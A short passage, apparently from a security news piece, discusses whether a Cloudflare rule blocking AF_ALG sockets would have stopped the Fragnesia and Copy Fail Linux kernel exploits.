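Cloudflare's rule, if it was still on, might have stopped the Fragnesia exploit that Galletta studied, because that exploit also sets up an AF_ALG socket. An attacker might be able to rewrite the Fragnesia exploit to work without the socket, but every version of the Copy Fail attack needs one to reach the faulty code.
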